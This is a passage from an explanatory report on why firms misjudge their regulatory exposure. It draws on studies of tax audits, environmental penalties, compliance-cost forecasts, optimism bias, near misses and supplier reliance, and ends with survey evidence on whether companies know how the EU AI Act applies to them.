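Firms that read 2% in their letter raised their payments about as much as firms that read 25%. The researchers' preferred version of the standard theory predicted that each extra percentage point would raise payments by about 4.5%. The experiment found an effect of −0.06%, with a margin of error that excluded anything above about 0.4%.

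Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that audits deter evasion by frightening owners, who then react to the danger without weighing how likely it is. They considered whether the letters had simply reminded owners of a risk they had stopped thinking about, but rejected this explanation because a reminder should wear off quickly, and a reminder of a high risk should work better than a reminder of a low one.

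Some of the experiment's results fit the scarecrow explanation less well. The public-goods letter never mentioned audits, yet it raised payments by 5.1% in the first year, so much of the letters' effect may come simply from the tax authority bringing up evasion. The estimate for the high-risk firms implies that those with a 50% probability of an audit paid about 5% more than those with a 25% probability. That difference may be due to chance (p = 0.13), but it is not much smaller than the effect of the audit-statistics letter. The experiment shows that firms respond to the odds of an audit far less than the theory predicts, but it is less certain that they ignore the odds altogether.

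### What American plant managers knew about penalties

The Uruguayan owners knew the size of the penalty, but American plant managers mostly underestimated penalties. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports a telephone survey of 233 plants in the same industries and regions as eight pollution cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in 2000. In one case, an executive at a Denver electroplating firm had let toxic metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. The firm paid $250,000 and the executive received a 12-month sentence.

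Only 42% of the managers recognized the case from their own industry, though 89% could recall a fine against another company. The median manager remembered eight fines nationwide over the past year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. The fines they remembered were unusually large. Of the managers who gave an amount for a case they described, 43% said $1 million or more, while the median fine in Louisiana was $16,750.

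The interviewers also described each industry's case as a hypothetical and asked managers what would happen to such a plant. The median manager put the chance of detection at 70%, and 92% of managers thought a detected plant would more likely than not be fined. But of the managers who estimated the fine, 68% guessed too low by a factor of about ten, and only 4% guessed too high by as much.

This counts against the idea that firms generally exaggerate penalties, although the choice of cases explains part of the result. The EPA had thought these cases worth a press release, and one company paid a civil penalty of $9 million, so a manager who guessed an ordinary fine would have guessed far too low. The 70% figure may be about right for a company that ignores 56 warnings, but it can't be checked because nobody knows how many serious violations go undetected.

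About 63% of the managers said their plant had at some point acted on news of a penalty elsewhere, most often by reviewing its own procedures. Managers were more likely to report such action if they could describe a particular case, but not if they thought detection and a fine were more likely. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a fine against another company reminds firms to check their own compliance and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. As in Uruguay, hearing about enforcement seems to have mattered more than the odds of being caught and fined.

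Small firms may feel the threat more than large ones. *Motivating Management* (2005), by the same three researchers, drew on interviews with managers in the electroplating and chemical industries. It found that enforcement of any kind worried small and medium-sized firms much more than large ones, and that the steady presence of inspectors mattered far more than any single penalty.

Firms' real expectations remain hard to measure. Earnhart and Friesen (2012) surveyed environmental managers at plants regulated under the US Clean Water Act, but asked about an invented scenario, partly to avoid measuring what the managers believed about future penalties. This method can show how managers react to a given risk, but not whether they judge their own risk correctly.

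### Do rules cost less than forecast?

Firms might also overestimate the cost of complying, but the best-known research tests government forecasts. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares agencies' cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of the cost. Most were American rules on pollution or workplace safety. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three. For the other 11, the forecast was about right or the evidence was unclear.

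Their forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were better. For rules from the EPA and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, these forecasts were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rule achieved less than planned. In a working paper with the same title, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) describe a 1976 rule on coke ovens that cost industry far less than OSHA had expected, mainly because plants did not fully comply.

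Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argues that such counts do not prove that agencies are biased. If a few rules turn out to be extremely expensive, they pull up the average, so most rules will cost less than a correct forecast of the average. Ratios mislead too. Suppose a rule will cost either $50 million or $150 million, with equal probability. The right forecast is $100 million, but the average ratio of forecast to outcome is:

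(100 ÷ 50 + 100 ÷ 150) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.33

Simpson, who worked at the EPA, ran a different test on 18 rules and found no statistically significant bias in the forecasts. With so few rules, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

Industry's own forecasts look worse. Simpson cites a 1980 study in which industry overestimated the capital cost of four rules out of five, compared with three out of five for the EPA. A 1997 study by Hart Hodges, which focused on industry forecasts, found that they were too high for all 12 rules and more than double the later cost for 11. Simpson's argument about averages can hardly explain that. In Simpson's numerical examples, about 59% of outcomes fall below a correct forecast, so 12 overestimates in a row would be very unlikely (0.59¹² ≈ 0.002). Apart from bias, a better explanation is that researchers tend to pick famous mistakes to study.

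### Lobbying or honest error?

An industry that opposes a rule has a reason to forecast a high cost, whatever its members privately expect. But Harrington and colleagues point out that firms can also overestimate honestly. Most firms won't pay engineers to find the cheapest way to meet a draft rule that may still change, so their analysts quote the price of equipment already on the market. Firms start looking seriously for savings once the rule is final.

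People outside industry also overestimate the burden of rules. When American officials set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they relied on an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to adapt and had to destroy only three.

A company's spending is better evidence of what it believes than its statements to lawmakers. The American acid rain program, created by a 1990 law, lets us compare the two. Power companies needed an allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and could buy and sell these allowances. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were as high as $1,500 a ton, but an allowance cost about $75 in 1997 and $150 in early 1999.

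That makes industry look wrong by a factor of ten or more. Smith, Platt and Ellerman call such comparisons "apples-to-oranges" in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*. The price of a spare allowance leaves out what companies have already spent on equipment. Harrington and colleagues judge that the total cost of the program's first phase matched the official forecast, because companies had spent so much on scrubbers, which remove sulfur from a plant's exhaust gases.

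Those scrubbers are the best evidence that the companies made an honest mistake. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, power companies invested heavily in scrubbers because they did not foresee how cheaply railways would carry low-sulfur coal from Wyoming. A company that had exaggerated its costs only to impress Congress would have had no reason to make that investment. Montero and Ellerman (1998), in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, likewise attribute the low prices mainly to mistaken expectations, compounded by investments that companies could not undo. Once a company has a scrubber, it will keep running it and sell the allowances it no longer needs, which lowers the price further.

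American utilities could often recover such spending from their customers, so the companies' money was not entirely at risk. The companies did expect cutting emissions to cost more than it had to, but their spending does not show that they believed the $1,500 figure.

### Do firms err in opposite directions at different steps?

Although the evidence is uneven, these findings suggest the hypothesis that firms underestimate how likely a rule is to apply to them and how far they fall short of it, but overestimate the chance of detection, the penalty and the cost of complying.

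| Belief | Usual error | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rule applies | Underestimate | Good for new or little-known laws, such as the GDPR in Britain in 2017, but many firms that say a law does not cover them are right |
| How far the firm falls short | Underestimate | Fair: many confident firms got the GDPR's rules on cloud providers wrong, but the surveys did not audit the firms they asked |
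| Chance of detection | Overestimate | One strong study, of a single tax in Uruguay |
| Size of the penalty | No consistent direction | About right in Uruguay, and too low for serious American pollution cases |
| Cost of complying | Overestimate | Industry forecasts were usually too high, but lobbying and the choice of cases inflate the result |

The part about penalties therefore does not hold, at least as a general claim. The fear of bankruptcy in Veritas's GDPR survey does not support it either, because respondents were choosing their worst worry rather than estimating a fine.

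None of these studies measures both halves of the hypothesis in the same firms. Bérgolo and colleagues compared beliefs about audits and penalties with the facts, but they studied only firms that already paid VAT and did not test whether owners knew how much tax they were failing to pay. Thornton and colleagues could not ask managers how likely their own plants were to commit the violation.

The age of the rules could also explain the pattern. The Uruguayan firms had been registered for tax for 15 years on average, and the United States had seriously enforced its environmental laws for more than 25 years when Thornton and colleagues published their study. Most of the evidence that firms underestimate comes from new laws. Perhaps firms underestimate every part of a new rule and overestimate the threat only after they have become used to inspectors. The NetRegs surveys are some evidence against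 this, because many British owners overlooked the harm their activities could do even though environmental law was not new. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to choose an old rule and a new one, ask the same firms whether each rule applies to them, whether they comply, how likely a fine is and what compliance would cost, and then send in auditors.

If a firm makes both errors, one may contribute to the other. Suppose a manager sees a 50% chance that the firm falls short of a rule, and the firm then goes three years without hearing from an inspector. If inspectors catch 70% of violators in that time, the manager should lower the estimate to 23%. If they catch only 12%, the manager should lower it only to 47%. A manager who overestimates detection will therefore treat silence as stronger evidence of compliance than it is. No study has tested whether managers reason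 this way, but such reasoning would explain how a firm can fear inspectors and still be overconfident about its compliance.

### How an overestimated cost leads to inaction

A firm can judge its exposure correctly and still do nothing because it overestimates the cost of complying. For example, a firm with an expected penalty of €6,300 might be able to close its compliance gap for €3,000. If its owner believes the work would cost €10,000, declining it seems sensible. The owner already knows the risk of fines, so a warning about them wouldn't help, but a reliable quote for the work could change the decision.

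Owners who overestimate the cost of compliance can stay mistaken for years, because they never start complying and so never learn the real cost. Those who underestimate it find out when the bills arrive. Owners who think full compliance is out of reach may also skip the cheap measures that would remove most of the risk.

Overestimating the cost of a rule can keep a firm from finding out whether the rule applies. An owner who expects to pay €10,000 if it does has a reason not to take the self-check. Fear of the authorities can have the same effect if owners think coming forward could lead to an inspection.

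## Why do organizations misjudge their exposure?

The remedy for a misjudgment depends on its cause. A leaflet about a new rule, for example, won't help a chief executive whose staff keep problems to themselves.

There are at least six plausible causes. Checking may cost more than it is worth, and a firm may gain by waiting or by not knowing. Neither of these requires a mistake. The other four involve a wrong belief. Managers may think their firm is safer than its peers, mistake luck for safety, assume that a supplier has dealt with the rule, or not hear bad news from their own staff.

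### Checking every rule costs too much

Few small firms look for new rules. PLANSPONSOR, an American trade publication on pension plans, reports a survey in which 82% of small-business owners said they typically discover new requirements in the normal course of business, and only 12% said they periodically search for them.

That can be sensible. Suppose that a firm faces 200 new rules, that each has a 1% chance of applying to it, and that checking one takes an hour of the owner's time, worth €50. If overlooking a rule that applies costs €2,000 on average, checking one rule is worth:

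0.01 × €2,000 = €20

An owner who refuses to spend €50 to save €20 is right every time. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 200 rules applies is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The owner will probably miss a rule that covers the firm, and an inspector will see a scope error. The owner misjudges the firm's exposure if they assume that no rule applies because they haven't heard of one. An owner who knowingly accepts the risk of missing a rule has not misjudged it.

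The harder a rule is to read, the more work it takes to check whether it applies. In a survey cited in *Helping Small Businesses Comply with Federal Regulations* (2020), 44% of respondents named the complexity of rules or the difficulty of interpreting them as their main regulatory problem, while 23% named the cost of complying.

Economists call this behaviour rational inattention. The theory predicts that firms will know more about a subject when they have more at stake. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kumar (2018) tested this prediction in *How Do Firms Form Their Expectations?*, using inflation rather than regulation. They surveyed general managers in New Zealand in six waves between 2013 and 2016, starting with 3,144 firms, and asked about recent inflation, which anyone can look up. Firms with more competitors, and firms that expected to change their prices soon, tended to be better informed.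 The manager's personal characteristics explained very little. Well under half of the firms tracked inflation, and the rest made errors five times as large on average.

The researchers also told some managers the central bank's inflation target. Those who had known little about it lowered their forecasts at once, but six months later their short-run forecasts were no different from the control group's. The effect of a single awareness campaign about a new rule might fade just as quickly. A campaign could still be enough for a one-step duty, such as registering, because the managers in the experiment cut their hiring and investment before the effect faded.

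Rational inattention can't explain why firms overlook rules that would clearly be worth the effort. Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, found such a case in American tax law. A firm that made a loss could deduct it from past profits and get an immediate refund, or save it to deduct from future profits. At a 35% tax rate, a $100 loss was worth $35 if the firm took the refund. If the firm had to wait two years to use the deduction, the loss was worth only $30.60 at a 7% discount rate.

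Zwick studied more than 1.2 million cases from 1998 to 2011 in which a firm could have claimed the refund, and only 37% did. Many of the others gave up more than 30% of the refund's value. Zwick points to the complexity of the tax code, which leaves some owners confused or unaware and causes tax provisions to interfere with one another. The cost of filing is a poor explanation because it would lead larger firms to claim more often, yet the very largest firms claimed less often than somewhat smaller ones.

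Refunds are an unusually good test of whether organizations miss rules out of ignorance, because wishful thinking or fear of liability might lead a manager to overlook a duty but gives no one a reason to leave a refund unclaimed.

### When not knowing or waiting pays

Looking for violations can be risky, because many laws set higher penalties for those the firm knew about. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A company that finds a violation in its own audit and doesn't fix it will struggle to argue that it was only negligent.

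Consider a firm that does have a gap, with a 5% chance of detection. Detection costs €200,000 if the firm did not know about the gap and five times as much if it did. Its expected costs are:

Does not look: 0.05 × €200,000 = €10,000

Looks and leaves the gap open: 0.05 × €1,000,000 = €50,000

Looks and closes the gap: the price of the repair

The firm gains from checking its exposure only if it can close the gap for less than €10,000, and nobody can estimate that cost without checking. But choosing not to check is dangerous, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

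There is little direct evidence of how often firms avoid information because they fear liability. The German companies that took legal advice and still did not register under NIS2 already knew about the law, so they were avoiding the regulator's attention rather than information. Coibion and colleagues found the opposite of avoidance, with more than 70% of managers saying they would look for more information after seeing bad economic news on television, compared with fewer than 30% after good news. But learning about a recession doesn't make a company liable for anything. A better test would be whether firms audit themselves more often under a law that protects them from penalties for problems they find and fix themselves. If they don't, fear of liability was probably not what had held them back.

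Waiting can pay even when knowledge carries no penalty, because the rule may change. Suppose that compliance costs €3,000 now, or €3,750 in a rush just before the deadline. If there is a 20% chance that the rule disappears first, the two options cost the same:

0.80 × €3,750 = €3,000

If the chance is higher than that, waiting is cheaper. Deadlines do slip, as the AI Act's did, and a similar argument can justify delaying a new security patch.

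*Helping Small Businesses Comply with Federal Regulations* cites a survey in which 39% of respondents had delayed or halted investments other than hiring because of uncertainty about a pending regulation. This shows that business owners react to uncertain rules, but not that they time their compliance work well, because the question was about business investment in general.

Firms that wait have not necessarily calculated that waiting is better for them. Zwick followed firms' later profits and found that most of those that had not claimed their tax refunds gained nothing by saving their losses for later, though waiting could have made sense for a firm that expected to use its loss well.

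### Thinking that one's own firm is safer

Managers know their own firm's precautions in detail, such as the backups, the firewall and the careful bookkeeper, but have only a vague idea of what other firms do. Their own firm therefore looks safer by comparison, and they underestimate its chance of trouble. This is a consequence error, and also a gap error if they overrate the precautions themselves.

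The psychologist Neil Weinstein documented this pattern in individuals in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, the students thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events were less likely.

*Unrealistic optimism on information security management* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2012) found the same bias in a survey of executives who manage information systems. The bias was stronger when the executives compared themselves with more distant organizations that shared less information, and it was associated with a belief that they could control the threats. *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2005), an earlier paper about ordinary computer users, cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies that found a large effect of perceived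 control on optimism (r = 0.49).

Comparisons of this kind have a serious weakness. Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, demonstrate that people with no bias at all can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. Imagine 100 firms, five of which will suffer a breach, and suppose that every firm somehow knows its own fate. The other 95 are right to say that their risk is below average. On a scale from −3 (much safer than average) to +3 (much less safe), those 95 might answer −1 and the five doomed firms +3. The average answer is:

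(95 × −1 + 5 × 3) ÷ 100 = −0.8

The firms look optimistic as a group, even though none of them is wrong about its own exposure. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for such statistical effects and found no remaining optimism.

The direction of the bias can also change with how common the event is. According to *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, people are too optimistic about rare misfortunes but too pessimistic about common ones. By that logic, a manager would underrate the firm's chance of a large fine relative to other firms, because such fines are rare, and overrate its relative chance of receiving a fraudulent email, because every firm receives them.

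An organization can also believe it is safer than others and still overestimate its own risk. Small firms in Uruguay, for example, overestimated their risk of a tax audit. An owner there who put the firm's own chance of an audit at 40% and other firms' at 60% would have been optimistic by Weinstein's measure but would still have greatly overestimated the firm's chance.

Studies that check beliefs against an outside fact are more convincing. Rhee and colleagues describe one from 2004 in which interviewers questioned 329 adult computer users, and technicians then scanned the users' machines. The users had underestimated how many viruses and spyware programs they had and overestimated how often they updated their protection. Rhee and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their business's chance of survival above 70%, but fewer than 25% of the businesses survived.

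Findings about home users and company founders may not apply to compliance managers. Founders are probably more optimistic than most people, because optimists are more likely to start companies. Nobody in these studies checked whether the executives who thought their organizations were safer than others had fewer breaches. If their organizations did have fewer, much of the apparent bias would be accurate judgment.

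### Mistaking luck for safety

A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but, by chance, did not. People tend to notice the good result and forget the luck. They count the event as a success, feel safer, and take a bigger risk next time, which leads to an error that does cause harm.

In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people with information about near misses chose riskier options than people without it.

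These people felt safer but may not have lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A survey that asks managers to estimate that probability could therefore miss the effect.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people with information about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. Newswise reports that the pattern held for specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as for the general public, so expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect.

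Several uneventful years can justify slightly less worry, but a near miss should raise a company's estimate of its risk. If attackers get into its server and happen to leave without taking anything, the company has learned that attackers can get in.

Dillon's *Close encounters* explains that a near miss makes people less careful if they see it as a disaster they avoided, but more careful if they see it as one that almost happened. It also cites a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, after Hurricane Bertha prompted evacuations but missed the state. The false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

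Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study of data from 1990 to 2007. The study found that airlines improved after near misses of types already known to cause accidents, but risked ignoring other types. In March 2000, the pilots of a Southwest Airlines jet used a steep, fast approach that had worked before. The jet ran off a short runway in Burbank, California, went through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station.

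By this account, organizations are least likely to learn from near misses when the rules and hazards are new, because these have no accident history. Inspections may mislead owners in a similar way. In the survey PLANSPONSOR reported, officials had visited 42% of the small businesses in the past year to inspect them or check their records. An owner whose fire exits passed may assume the business also complies with rules the inspector never checked. This is only a guess, because the experiments on near misses were about hazards rather than inspections.

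### Assuming that the supplier has taken care of it

A firm that buys a product or service often stops checking for compliance because it assumes that the supplier knows the rules and has followed them. When the law leaves the duty with the buyer, the firm makes a gap error, or a scope error if it thinks the rule applies only to the supplier.

Half of the confident firms in Veritas's GDPR survey made this mistake about their cloud providers. How much harm it does depends on the supplier. Most small American firms pay someone to help with their tax return, so Zwick used tax records to measure what happened when a firm changed preparers. Certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim the refund for a client than preparers with no professional licence. Moving from a preparer with small clients to one with large clients (from the 10th to the 90th percentile) raised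 the claim rate by 6.4 points.

A firm that hires a sharper manager might switch to a better tax preparer and also start claiming refunds, which would make the preparer's effect look larger than it was. Zwick therefore also examined firms whose preparer had died or moved away, and found similar effects. The choice of preparer made no difference to the largest firms, which hire the best preparers or have their own tax departments.

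So how a small firm responds to a rule depends partly on which preparer it hired. But the effect is moderate compared with the average claim rate of 37%, so weak preparers explain only some of the missed refunds. The study also does not measure what owners believed about their preparers.

Relying on a supplier is often the right decision. A baker who hires a good accountant will do better than one who reads the tax code alone. But buyers misjudge their exposure when they can't tell a good supplier from a bad one, or don't know which duties are still theirs. Companies that accept an AI vendor's safety claims unchecked run the same risk. If buyers knew that the duty was theirs and had contracts that made the supplier pay for failures, their inaction would be a reasonable way to share the risk.

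### Bad news that stops on the way up

The people who see a problem first are usually not the people who decide about money. Reporting it may bring them extra work or blame, so they leave some problems out, and so do their managers. If each of three levels passes on 70% of the problems it hears about, the share that reaches the top is:

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

A board that knows it hears of only a third of its problems can estimate the total by multiplying the number reported by three. Directors underestimate their organization's exposure when they assume that having no reports means there are no problems.

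Surveys of executives fit this account but don't test it. In a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti and Oxford University, 86% of 250 chief executives, board members and other business leaders were confident that their company was doing everything it possibly could to protect customer data (IT Brew, 2024). The survey's creators noted that chief executives tend to talk their companies up, so some may have been less sure than they said. An IBM report described by eWeek found a "confidence paradox", in which executives' views of security depend on their role. A spokesperson for IBM, which sells security services, suggested that executives who are further from security feel more comfortable about it and generally want to hear that things are going well.

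The best look inside an organization comes from Taylor, Brice and Robinson (2016), in *Perception deception*. Over six months they interviewed 24 employees, from tellers to executives, at First South Savings, an American financial institution. They also read its policies and examiners' reports and looked around its offices after hours. The chief executive began by rating its information security at eight out of ten. The researchers found that:

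- IT staff left dial-in modems switched on and never changed the passwords, because it was easier than turning the modems on whenever a supplier needed access. Suppliers did not tell them when an employee left, so former employees could still get in.
- A caller who claimed to be from the IT department phoned 60 employees and asked for their passwords. Ten calls went to voicemail, and all of the other 50 people gave their passwords. The chief financial officer had expected most to refuse.
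- Cleaners emptied the desk bins for confidential paper into the ordinary garbage. Employees thought the paper went to the shredder.

After hearing this, the chief executive said that "on the people side" the rating was more like a three. The fall from eight to three exaggerates the change, because the eight covered security as a whole and the three covered only staff behaviour. Still, the chief executive called the institution "wide open".

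Only the modems are a clear case of filtering, since the IT staff knew about that risk and the executives did not. Apparently nobody knew about the risk from the bins. The people phoned about passwords included managers and executives, so some of them had probably seen that problem themselves. Much of the bad news was never reported upward because nobody was collecting it. The institution's culture stressed honour and trust, and managers thought checking on staff was redundant and possibly insulting.

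This evidence comes from one institution, and the researchers set out to study overoptimism. A stronger test would be to ask executives and junior staff in many organizations the same questions and compare their answers with inspection results. If junior staff were as confident and as wrong as the executives, filtering would not be the cause.

### From a manager's bias to an organization's error

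A manager's bias may not affect the organization's judgment, because other people may correct the error before anyone acts on it. An organization can also be wrong when everyone in it behaves sensibly, for example when each level of management passes on most, but not all, of what it hears.

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that what a firm does depends on which issues come to its managers' attention, and that the firm's rules, meetings and reporting lines largely determine this. Knowing the managers' personal traits is therefore not enough to predict what the firm will do. To show how situations shape behavior, Ocasio cites experiments in which people littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least when a single piece of litter on the ground reminded them of the norm. Similarly, British business owners in the NetRegs surveys recognized far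 more environmental risks once an interviewer read out the list of activities. The New Zealand survey also supports Ocasio's argument, since a firm's circumstances explained more of its knowledge of inflation than its manager's characteristics did.

Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, trace a long tradition of research that treats organizations as a response to the limits of human attention. A compliance officer is one way to direct that attention. The officer reads the rules so that others don't have to, which saves the company a lot of checking. But everyone else can then stop looking, and the company depends on the officer's warnings reaching someone with the budget to act on them.

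Committees help when their members make different mistakes, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. But five directors who have never been through a breach may all underestimate the chance of one, and then their average estimate will also be too low. If some members remember a near miss as a warning and others as proof of strength, it is unclear which view the committee will adopt. Dillon names this as a question for future research.

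The behaviour of staff outside the management team is also part of the gap that managers have to estimate. *Optimism amid risk* (Fatoki, Shen and Mora-Monge, 2024), a survey of American employees outside IT departments, found that the more optimistic ones behaved less securely. If managers are optimistic too, they will underestimate a risk that their staff are making worse.

At First South Savings, auditors made the problem worse when they should have been the best correction for it. According to Taylor and colleagues, the outside auditors and federal examiners worked from a checklist that the institution's own chief information officer had filled in, and they never verified it. The chief operating officer remembered the audit firm trying to hack into the systems, so there may have been some technical testing, but the reports did not cover staff behaviour. The executives treated the reports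 as independent confirmation, even though they partly repeated the IT department's own opinion.

Adding a second check can reduce the number of problems found. If a company and its auditor each find 80% of problems independently, together they find 96% (1 − 0.2²). If each relaxes because the other is there and finds only 50%, together they find 75% (1 − 0.5²), less than the 80% that one careful check would have found alone. An audit corrects a company's bias only if the auditor collects fresh evidence. At First South Savings, 60 phone calls revealed a weakness that yearly examinations had missed.

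An organization can misjudge its exposure for several of these reasons at once. The executives at First South Savings were confident because they had never had a breach, they trusted their IT department, and the auditors seemed to agree. Fixing one of these causes would have left the other two. The remedies below are based on how each cause works, but they may not succeed in practice.

| Cause | Usual error | Remedy it suggests |
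|---|---|---|
| Checking costs too much | Scope | A short list of activities that bring a firm under the rule |
| Not knowing or waiting pays | Scope or gap, or no error at all | Lower penalties for problems that firms find and fix themselves, and deadlines that hold |
| Managers think their firm is safer than its peers | Consequence, sometimes gap | Test results from the firm itself instead of general warnings |
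| Luck looks like safety | Consequence | Near-miss records that describe how close the harm came |
| The firm assumes the supplier has taken care of it | Gap, sometimes scope | Contracts that say who must do what, and checks on the product |
| Bad news stops on the way up | Gap | Direct checks by someone outside the reporting line |

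## Do companies that use AI know which AI rules apply to them?

Many companies that use AI don't know whether the EU AI Act covers them. This is harder to work out than under NIS2, where a company's sector and size usually determine whether it is covered. Under the AI Act, a company has to check each AI system it uses separately, and its duties depend on what it uses the system for.

### What a deployer has to do

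The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into risk classes, mostly by their purpose. An email spam filter carries minimal risk, and a shop's chatbot falls under transparency rules. Software that screens CVs is high-risk. The Act bans software that reads employees' emotions at work, with narrow exceptions. These examples come from the test cases in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026).

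The main duties of a deployer start at different times:

| What a deployer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as reading employees' emotions | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Develop its staff's understanding of AI ("AI literacy") | Since 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Label deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Not use AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
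| Meet the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | From 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the duties for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The dates reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which the law firm Cooley summarizes. This July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties but left most others unchanged. A company that has heard only that "the AI Act has been postponed" could therefore overlook duties that already apply to it.

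It can be hard to tell what even a duty already in force requires. Deployers originally had to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the new wording, the European Commission and national governments "support and facilitate" companies in developing that understanding. Cooley reads the change as reducing the evidence of compliance a company needs without changing the substance of the duty.

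Companies can also be unsure who is responsible for a duty. The Act requires the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are talking to a machine. But *Entrepreneurs take little action to comply with AI legislation*, from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), lists telling customers about a chatbot among the responsibilities of businesses that use AI. Following that advice does no harm, but a business that relies on it would slightly misunderstand how the Act divides duties.

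The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before it uses such a system on them. A deployer must also inform people when a stand-alone high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

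### A company that buys hiring software

Suppose a haulage company with 80 employees buys a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A recruiter interviews the ten at the top.

The company is a deployer because it uses the program in its professional work under the maker's name. The program is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes personnel matters as the main high-risk use. The recruiter's role doesn't change the classification. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people, and a program that ranks applicants on their personal details normally profiles them.

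The company's high-risk duties would start on 2 December 2027. But according to Orrick, a stand-alone system that reached the EU market before that date comes under the high-risk rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. If the company buys an established program in 2026 and the design stays the same, the company may never have to meet those duties.

That exception depends partly on the supplier. If the supplier redesigns the program in 2028, the company could take on a full set of duties through a software update it barely noticed. To know whether the rules apply, the company needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce such changes.

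The company would itself become a provider if it sold the program under its own name, or if it set up a cheaper general chatbot to rank the applicants instead. That could bring much heavier duties, because a provider of a high-risk system has to produce technical documentation, run a quality management system and have the system's conformity assessed.

So in December 2026 the owner could truthfully say that the company is a deployer under the Act, but also that the hiring rules don't apply yet and may never apply to this program. A survey that asks only whether the Act affects the company could get a yes or a no.

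### Who has heard of the Act?

In June 2025, KVK surveyed 651 Dutch entrepreneurs, including self-employed people, about the Act. Half did not know the law, and only 7% were well informed. Four in ten did not know whether it would affect them, and 2% to 3% were actively preparing for it.

Most of these people had little to prepare for. Only three in ten used applications such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. If users were as likely as everyone else to be unaware of the Act, the share of entrepreneurs who used AI without knowing the law was:

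0.30 × 0.50 = 15%

The true share is probably lower, because people who use AI have more reason to have heard of the Act. KVK also says that small businesses using generative AI usually face only minor obligations. The survey is therefore good evidence that few small businesses know the Act, but weaker evidence that many underestimate what it could cost them.

The German trade association Bitkom has surveyed companies with at least 20 employees every summer since 2024. Its *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024) ("one in four companies is looking into the AI Act") reports on 602 of them. Of these, 24% had never heard of the Act, another 24% had looked into it or were doing so, and 16% said they never would.

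A year later, awareness was higher. Of the 604 companies in Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) ("breakthrough in artificial intelligence"), 11% had not yet looked into the Act. The other main answers were:

- 23% expected it to cover them as users of AI, and 1% as providers.
- 32% thought it did not affect them.
- 30% were still checking.

The latest survey, of 603 companies, ran from early July to mid-August 2026, so the amending law took effect partway through. Two years after the Act became law, more than a third of the companies considered themselves covered as users, and another third were still checking whether it applied to them, according to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026) ("majority of companies use AI").

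### Using AI without feeling covered

AI use grew faster than the belief that the Act applied. In 2025, 36% of the German companies used AI but only 24% expected the Act to cover them, so at least 12% of all companies, or one in three AI users, used AI without expecting to be covered. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) ("for the first time, a majority of companies use AI") reports that 57% used AI by 2026. A little over a third considered themselves covered, so the share using AI without expecting to be covered had grown to roughly 20% of all companies.

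Some of these companies were still checking whether the EU AI Act applied to them. Most of the rest were technically wrong, because they were deployers, the Act's term for organizations that use AI. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, pointed out in 2024 that the Act covers even companies that use off-the-shelf AI, including when employees use it without the company's knowledge. A company can't list tools it doesn't know about, so even after a careful check, some will still be wrong about whether the Act applies to them.

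But a company that uses AI only to draft marketing texts has few duties, so it matters little if it wrongly thinks it has none. For AI rules, the share of companies that wrongly say "not affected" is less informative than the share that unknowingly run a high-risk system, which none of these surveys measured.

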